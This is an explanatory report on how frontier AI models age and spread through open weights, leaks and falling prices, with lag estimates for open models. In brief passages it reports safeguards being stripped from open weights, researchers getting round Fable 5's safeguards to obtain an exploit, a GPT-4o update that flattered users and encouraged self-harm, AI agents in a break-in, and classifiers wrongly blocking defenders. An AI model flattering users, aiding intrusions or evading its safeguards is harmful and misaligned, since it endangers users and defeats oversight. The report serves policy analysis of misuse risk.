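# How frontier AI models become obsolete and reach the public through open release, leaks and copying

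## What it means for a frontier model to age and spread

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, and no model stays there for long. Anthropic, a leading US developer, released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February. In April 2026 its Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that British government testers had yet seen. In June GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone may download, got as far as Opus 4.5 had in a simulated attack on a corporate network, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). In those seven months, better models overtook Opus 4.5, and an ability that only Anthropic's customers had been able to use became available to a much wider public. The spread of a capability to more people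 is called diffusion.

### Weights, access and safeguards

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. After that, they stay fixed unless someone trains the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or change it.

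An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A closed model's weights stay private, and users send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner, through an app or an interface for other software (an API). Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models, but the work happens on the provider's machines and customers never receive the weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", but they are usually less open than that term implies. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and without their training code. This distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model.

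Closed models can have several layers of safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes those on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check each exchange and block those that look harmful, and staff analyse patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners, under the name Mythos 5. Much of the caution that users see therefore comes from systems on the server, outside the model's weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the safeguards trained into the weights, and further training can often remove those too.

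### Obsolescence and retirement

In this report, a frontier model becomes obsolete when it loses its frontier status to newer, better models. Its weights don't change, so it can still do everything it could do at launch.

A model is usually considered obsolete when its use falls. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers and measured how soon each model's use peaked and how long it stayed above half that peak. With each later release year, the time to the peak was 27% shorter and the lifespan 23% shorter. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and those from 2023 after about a year and a half. Newer models have had less time to show a late peak, which could exaggerate the trend, though Trišović reports that it holds when the sample excludes models below a minimum age. These figures measure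 which models researchers choose to use. Researchers drop a model because a better one exists, but people for whom the old model is good enough can have no reason to switch.

Old open models stay in service. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own machine. They saw the model names "llama3" and "mistral" on 360 of 362 days of observation. Meta had released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024. The models on these servers were available to use, though their presence does not prove that anyone was using them.

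Retirement is a separate event, which happens when a provider stops serving a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out four stages. An "active" model has full support, a "legacy" model gets no more updates, a "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a "retired" model fail. The provider usually still has the weights, but outsiders can no longer use the model, and this can happen quickly. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) looked at 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out, or was due to within two years. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the papers that used it came out after its retirement. Open-weight models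 have no retirement date in this dataset because no provider can set one.

A model can become obsolete while it is still on sale, and a provider can retire a model that is still more capable than anything the public can download. Neither the date a model becomes obsolete nor the date it is retired shows when an ability becomes generally available.

The rule that a model's abilities do not shrink holds exactly for a fixed set of weights but only loosely for a product name. Wolfrath and colleagues warn that providers may update a hosted model without telling anyone. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 research records, found that only seven identified the tested system precisely enough to rule out an unannounced change. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model, surround it with better software or give it more computing time per question, all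 of which may raise its performance above its launch level.

### Copies, equivalents and hosted access

When people say that a capability has "got out", they may mean that a copy of the original model is circulating, that a different model can now do the same things, or that more people can use the original on its owner's servers. These cases differ in who controls the capability and in the chance of withdrawing it.

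People can get a copy of the original model when its developer publishes it or when it is leaked or stolen. Each holder then controls their own copy. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and cannot withdraw it. The model is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Holders are limited by the substantial computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest open models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Download figures are consistent with this limit. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert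 and Brand, 2026), and the strongest open models are many times that size.

Another company can train a different model of equal ability, perhaps partly on the first model's outputs (distillation). The first developer has no say in whether that company publishes the weights. If the company publishes them, nobody can withdraw them. If it keeps them private, it can shut down its own service but not other developers' services. The lag, meaning the time between the first closed model to reach a level of ability and the first open-weight model to reach it, has recently been a matter of months.

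Whether two models are equal can depend on the task, so one overall score may not reflect every ability. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on the UK AI Security Institute's short hacking exercises. In long simulated attacks, where a model has to plan and carry out dozens of steps by itself, GLM-5.2 only reached the level of Opus 4.5. The institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

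The provider of a hosted model, or a government with power over that provider, can end access to the model within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received a US order to cut off all foreign nationals at 5:21 pm on June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day with an improved classifier. Even when access ends, users keep whatever text and code the model has already produced for them.

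The same episode shows why the three cases need separate treatment. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the task on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the order took a model away from users for more than two weeks while the ability that had caused the alarm stayed available in other models.

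### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can change a hosted model in one place. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, but returned to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open release of gpt-oss-120b, which for practical reasons cannot be rolled back in this way.

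Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual bad actors. But removal doesn't affect copies that people have stored at home or uploaded elsewhere, and nobody has a list of those copies. Lambert and Brand counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026 of the roughly 1,500 open language models they track, but automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and serve it to many people. The total shows that the scale is large, but not where the copies are.

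Repairs have the same problem, because a developer can publish a corrected version but each holder decides whether to install it. Xu and colleagues found that, for five known security flaws in the software running the Ollama servers, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the vulnerable addresses upgraded in place during the year. The owners had good reason to fix those flaws, whereas a person who wants a model for its harmful abilities has a reason not to replace it. Tse and colleagues note that once one skilled person has stripped a model of its safeguards, the altered version can circulate among people who could not have removed them themselves.

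Even after a harmful open-weight model is released, halting downloads slows its spread and a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The replacement works on ordinary users, who switch to whatever is better, but the old file remains as capable as it was.

A developer can publish private weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Publishing can still be the right decision, but a mistaken decision to publish is harder to correct than a mistaken decision to withhold.

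### What open weights are good for

The benefits and risks of open weights both arise because the holder needs nobody's permission. According to the UK AI Security Institute, users can host a model privately, so that no data goes back to its maker, adapt it to a particular task, and pay only for the computing. They also get a dependable base that no provider can alter or discontinue, which the biomedical researchers whose models vanished did not have. The institute says open weights also make collaboration easier and allow safety research that requires looking inside a model, including some of its own. Its earlier post adds transparency, testing by many independent people, and a less concentrated market.

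Bengio and colleagues put more stress on who gets to take part. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model. If its weights are available, groups with less money can study it and build on it, adapting it to minority languages that large companies neglect, or to legal drafting and medical notes. Having more outsiders examine a model also makes it more likely, though not certain, that somebody finds a harmful flaw.

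Open weights also help defenders. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly treated the investigators' work as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made the general case for open weights in a July 2026 letter urging governments not to prohibit them. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. But he also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

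So the dispute is about the dangerous cases. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk, but they make a small error in applying it to frontier models. The report limits this view to models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous", and even for those it makes the answer depend on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. The list of benefits therefore does not settle whether a model near the frontier should be openly released.

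### The questions to answer, in order

Judging when a given capability will be widely available, and what that means for misuse, can be broken into six steps.

1. **How cheap is it?** A model that anyone may use is still out of reach for most people if each serious task costs thousands of dollars, so the price of a fixed level of ability comes before everything else.
2. **How soon will an open-weight model match it?** The answer sets the preparation window, the time defenders have between a capability's first appearance and its general availability.
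3. **By which route will it arrive?** An open rival is one possibility. Others are an old model that its developer publishes, a leaked or stolen copy, distillation, and resold access to a hosted model.
4. **With what safeguards?** This depends on the route. A hosted model may arrive with all its layers of protection in place, a stolen one with very few.
5. **For which harms is it enough?** Some kinds of misuse need the newest model and others were within reach of models from years ago. What counts is the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount, can still add up to a large increase.
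6. **What should the developer or the government do?** The options are to release, delay or withhold the weights, and to use whatever time remains to strengthen defences. Withholding one model buys little if an equal one is about to appear in the open, which is why this decision has to wait for the other five answers.

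## Working out how fast an old capability gets cheaper

An AI capability has two costs: a large one-off cost to train a model that has it, and a running cost for the computing each task uses. The training cost limits how many organisations can produce an equal model, and the running cost limits who can use the model and how often.

### The falling cost of training an equal model

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. A developer invests i dollars. The function f_h turns the money into computation, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a turns the computation into performance p, at a rate that depends on how good the training methods are. Together:

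p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a model's error rate on test data. Capabilities are what a model can do in the world, and they can appear quite suddenly as performance gradually improves.

Both functions improve with time. Chips give more computation per dollar, and better methods get more performance out of the same computation, so a fixed budget buys a better model each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. It leads to the access effect, which is that a given level of performance costs less each year. Suppose that reaching some level cost $10 million last year. Spending $10 million this year would exceed that level, so a smaller sum is now enough to reach it.

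Their figures allow a rough estimate of the speed. The computation available per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a 1.4-fold increase each year. The computation needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold decrease each year. Together, these rates imply that the cost of reaching that accuracy should fall about 3.6-fold a year. The actual cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. There is less data on language models, but the one case is similar. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

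### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three developers: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. Their example has no numbers, so suppose the three have fixed budgets of $100 million, $1 million and $10,000, that a certain capability costs $100 million to train today, and that the cost of training any given capability falls 3.6-fold a year.

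| | Today | After 3.6 years | After 7.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training the capability | $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Who can afford it | Large investor | Also the company | Also the individual |
| What the large investor's budget buys, at today's prices | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 trillion |

Everyone eventually gets the capability, but the large investor is still ahead by then, because the progress that helped the others also increased what $100 million can buy. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at the few companies that spend the most, and those companies may not notice them all before release.

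The leaders' budgets are growing too, so the frontier gets more expensive to reach even as every level of capability below it gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment in computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. According to more recent Epoch AI research, cited in the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

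### When the pattern breaks

Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a bigger budget now adds nothing useful. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, everyone else can catch up completely. Pilz and colleagues hope that large developers will use their better models to protect against misuse of weaker ones, but at a ceiling large developers no longer have better models. They can still run more copies, but the outcome depends mostly on whether the task favours attack or defence.

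The simple model also assumes all developers share the same methods. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A company's secret methods spread only when staff change jobs, someone leaks them or a rival finds them independently. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which are probably cheaper for them to use than for outsiders. So the cost of matching an old model falls more slowly for other developers than for the leaders.

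In the example above, each developer trains its own model, and the individual waits more than seven years. If the large investor publishes its model's weights, the wait ends that day. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and from then on nobody needed a training budget to have a model at that level. A hosted service also saves its users the cost of training, so in both cases the cost to track is that of running the model.

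### The falling price of using a model

The best-known estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates over the past three years, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly in game-based puzzles, at 7- to 10-fold.

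If the price of a capability falls by a factor of 13 each year, it falls by a factor of 13^(m/12) in m months. That is a factor of about 2.4 after four months and 3.6 after six.

The average combines fast early price declines with slower later ones. When models first reach a level of performance, its price falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology remove that premium. The table applies these rates to a task that costs $1,000 today. The middle row assumes that the quarterly rate falls smoothly from 66% to 32% over two years.

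| Capability | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (13-fold a year) | $425 | $277 | $77 |
| Just reached for the first time | about $260 | about $140 | about $30 |
| Already two years old (4.7-fold a year) | $597 | $461 | $213 |

The middle row is the relevant one for judging when a worrying new ability will become affordable, and its figure is well below the headline average.

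Age also explains most of Roodman and Bye's most striking example. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 725-fold, whereas the average fall of 13-fold a year would give only 47-fold over 18 months. (Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the score as 81.25%. The two figures agree if the 75% is corrected for guessing, since someone who knows three quarters of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score 81.25% on average.)

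The example starts when the level was new, so it covers the steepest part of the curve. With the same smooth slowdown as in the table, a new capability should get roughly 100 times cheaper in 18 months. The remaining factor of about seven probably comes from the choice of example. It tracks one score on one test, and the price of a single score drops suddenly whenever a cheaper model reaches it, as happened at the end of this period.

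### How far to trust the 13-fold figure

Other estimates are mostly lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance falls 5 to 10-fold a year, and Epoch AI has used the same rough range. Epoch AI's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.) In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

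The rate depends heavily on the task and score chosen. An earlier Epoch AI estimate found that prices per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a 40-fold fall for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. *The Price of Progress* cites work showing that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. A forecast for a particular capability should use the trend on similar tasks, if anyone has measured it.

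Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much slower decline. Zhu collected about 21,000 posted prices for some 3,200 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted price per token roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

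Much of this gap comes from what the two studies measure. Zhu follows prices across the whole market, where many customers keep moving to newer models that write more. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that still reaches a fixed score, which is closer to the situation of someone who wants one particular old ability and will take it from any supplier. Price trends based on benchmarks can also depend heavily on which benchmarks are used. When Zhu left out those that may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a large part of the whole estimated fall. The Epoch figures depend on benchmarks too, and developers may tune models to the well-known ones.

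List prices per token are a poor guide to what a task costs. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared the actual cost of eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the pairings, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was listed at 80% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more across all the tasks, because models differ widely in how much they write and how many steps they take. The same model can also use nearly ten times as many tokens on one run of a question as on another. The useful measure is therefore the cost of a finished task averaged over many attempts, and the UK AI Security Institute's cost per test run is close to that.

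Prices can also fall because investors subsidise them. Nils Lehr raised this in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, asking how the curve would look with AI companies' losses added. A subsidy helps people who use a hosted model, but not those who run a model on their own machine. *The Price of Progress* tries to exclude the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and attributes about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms. Multiplying that by the older trend in chips, 1.4-fold a year, gives a little over fourfold, which is probably nearer to what a self-hosting user gains.

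Epoch imagines that the first AI system able to do a complex piece of software work does it for $50,000. Someone with $500 to spend has to wait for the price to fall 100-fold. That takes nearly three years if the price falls fivefold a year, and 22 months if it falls 13-fold a year. On the faster curve for new capabilities, it takes about 18 months. Defenders would do better to plan on the shorter times, since preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late.

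### How much hardware a model needs

Anyone who wants to run an open-weight model without a provider needs enough memory to hold its weights. The estimate is simple:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter (one number in the weights) in 16 bits, or two bytes. Users can round these numbers to 4 bits, or half a byte, which cuts the memory needed to a quarter but lowers quality somewhat. The table shows the memory needed for a 20-billion-parameter model, about the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and for two much larger Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The last column gives the number of top-end gaming graphics cards needed, at 32 GB of memory each.

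| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 32 GB cards at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-billion model | 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1.5 TB | 372 GB | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 44 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs working memory for the text it is handling, and long tasks need more of it. Fine-tuning generally takes more memory than running the model. But a user who accepts much slower answers can keep part of the model in a computer's ordinary memory or on disk. At $2,500 a card, the cards for GLM-5.2 would cost about $30,000 and those for Kimi K3 about $110,000, not counting the machines that hold them. A small company could pay that, but few individuals would.

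### What runs on a home computer

Smaller models are also catching up with old frontier models. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the frontier with open-weight models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. It used three sets of test scores and one ranking based on users' votes. The small models matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. By the formula above, EXAONE needs about 16 GB at 4 bits, so it fits easily on the card.

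Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The result also assumes a $2,500 graphics card, which most people don't own. Epoch AI therefore overstated the finding's reach when it listed it among its top insights of 2025 and added that models which run on a personal computer are accessible to billions of people.

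The finding is now well over a year old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work on the subject, showed no newer estimate for consumer hardware in late November 2026. The closest thing to an update is a forecast from a conference talk reported by AI Engineer (2026). The speaker, Osman, predicted that a future, more efficient model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a 32 GB card within about 18 months, an estimate he called conservative. GLM-5.2 itself would have to shrink about twelvefold to fit. In simulated network attacks it performs like Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. If Osman is right and the smaller model keeps that ability, it would reach a home computer about two years after it reached the frontier, twice the upper end of Epoch's range. Long tasks that need planning may take longer to fit into small models than exam questions do, but one forecast is weak evidence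 for that.

### Why home hardware is a weak barrier

Few people need to own the hardware for large open-weight models, because companies host them and charge by the token, as the closed developers do. The Brooks Review's *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026) estimates that one task from a broad set of benchmarks costs about 19 cents with GLM-5.2 and 72 cents with Kimi K3, compared with $1.61 with Claude Fable 5. These estimates are approximate because they count only the text the models write, and the token count for Kimi K3 is partly inferred. Even if they are several times too low, a task on a model that needs $30,000 of graphics cards costs less than a coffee.

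A company that hosts an open-weight model can still refuse requests and close accounts. Someone who wants to avoid that can rent a server by the hour and load the weights themselves, including a version with the safeguards removed. A server with eight data-centre cards of 80 GB each has 640 GB, enough to hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits and leave memory for running it. At an illustrative rate of $3 per card per hour, the server costs $24 an hour. Five hours would cost $120, and the $30,000 price of the gaming cards would cover 1,250 hours.

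Renting a server leaves traces. The owner may know who paid and can cut the customer off if someone reports abuse, though the owner may not be able to see what the model is writing. Setting up a model of this size also takes some skill. These obstacles are separate from the price of hardware, and a forecast that relies on a model's size to keep it out of most people's hands will usually be too optimistic. Cost still matters for misuse that depends on volume. At 19 cents a task, 100 attempts with GLM-5.2 cost $19 and a million cost $190,000, so a fall in price helps someone running a mass scam much more than someone who needs a single answer.

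## Measuring how long open models take to match closed ones

In June 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which allowed anyone to run the model on a rented server. Closed models had already been able to do the same things for several months. Recent estimates of this lag range from about two to ten months. The researchers mostly agree on the arithmetic, but they use different tests and different definitions of a match.

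### The basic calculation

The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a measure, such as the score on a test or a set of tests.
2. Take an open-weight model's score, S, and the date its weights came out, D.
3. Find the earliest date, T, on which any closed model had a score of at least S.
4. Subtract one date from the other: lag = D − T.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The comparison covered every open-weight model that beat all earlier ones, 23 out of 324. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, the index combines nine evaluations, including PhD-level science questions, scientific programming and work at a computer's command line. GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, scored 51. The first closed model to reach that score was GPT-5.4,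 which OpenAI had released 103 days (3.4 months) earlier, on March 5. Among the 23 models, the widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

Closed models had already been at GLM-5.2's level for 3.4 months when it came out. That figure doesn't measure how far GLM-5.2 was behind the best closed model. Claude Fable 5, released a week earlier, scored 60, nine points higher, and the calculation doesn't estimate how long open models would need to close that gap. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also scored 60 in August, on a slightly revised version of the index. That suggests a lag of about two months, but Artificial Analysis listed GLM-5.3 as proprietary, so its weights may have been released after the hosted service.

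The two dates can also differ for other models. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The calculation uses the later date because the developer controls access until then.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts many tests on one scale

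Any single benchmark is useful only for a while. Once the leading models score close to 100%, its scores no longer separate them, and a test hard enough for the newest models is too hard for old ones. A simple average of many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because few models have been tested on all of them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The American centre also uses a version of this method, which CAISI (2026) explains by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. If one student gets 60% on a hard paper and another gets 90% on an easy one, the marks alone don't show who is better. But if other students sat both papers, their marks show how much harder the first one is, and correcting for that difference puts all the students on one scale.

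In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, the chance p that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = σ(θ − δ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the models' actual results. Epoch AI's version uses a model's overall score on each benchmark and also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

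The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale in its October 2025 data by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. How much time a point represents depends on how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

### What Epoch AI's four months means

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026 it estimated a gap of four months, or 8 points, for the period since January 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

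Both estimates are averages over time. In the May analysis, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The lag therefore grows every day until a better open model comes out. Suppose an open model arrives three months behind and its successor two months later. The lag climbs from three months to five over those two months and averages four, while the release-day calculation gives three.

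The word "significantly" makes a bigger difference. A model's ECI is uncertain because it depends on which benchmark results are included, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the results. It used a generous rule, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six.

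The 8-point gap also suggests the longer figure, because the frontier gains 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to gain 8. Four months is therefore better read as the shortest lag that fits the data than as the most likely one.

Step 3 of the calculation also involves choosing which closed model to count from, because closed models improve in jumps and an open model usually lands between two of them. Kimi K2.6 had an ECI of 151.6 when Moonshot published it on April 20, 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. The rule counts from Gemini 3 Pro, the first of the two with at least K2.6's score, and gives a lag of five months. But K2.6 had passed only GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. Measuring how long a particular closed model's abilities stayed out of public hands requires counting from that model, and the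 answer will often be longer than the published lag.

### The estimates side by side

Other attempts to measure this delay use different tests. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. An independent spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks set several score thresholds on each and measured how long after a closed model an open one crossed the same threshold. It separated public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, from private ones.

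The third comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history. They divide it into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open models took in each era to match the first closed model.

| Date | Source and measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI: ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months (7 points) |
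| Spring 2026 | Independent comparison: 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| May 2026 | CAISI: nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI: ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points), or 6 under the stricter rule |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb: Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute: hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
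| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues: four tests of agents | 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, 6 to pass GPT-5.2 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI: questions about photos of IKEA furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI: cyber version of the ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber index in the last row works like the general one. Epoch AI built it from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

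These estimates do not establish whether the lag is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025, and the gap on the Artificial Analysis index has fallen from nearly ten months to between two and three and a half months. But the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, but the change may mean little because the first figure covers almost three years and the second covers five months.

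Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim about the trend, that catch-up time has halved with each era. Llama 3.1 passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after about 17 months. DeepSeek's updated R1 closed the gap to OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Three points are thin evidence for a trend, and the last one depends on which closed model starts the era. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2, catch-up time still fell from the previous era, but by less than a third. It would be unwise to forecast another halving, to about two and a half months, for the next era.

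### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber study

For anyone concerned with misuse, the most informative study is one the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026. It covers a specific dangerous ability, and the institute ran the tests itself.

The first part used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight require an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

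GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.3-Codex, also from February 2026, did about equally well. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute has 96 such tasks but used 70 to compare the results with those of older models. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

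The second part was a long attack on a simulated corporate network with about 20 computers in four sections. Each model started with a foothold in the network and had to complete a chain of 32 steps without help. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

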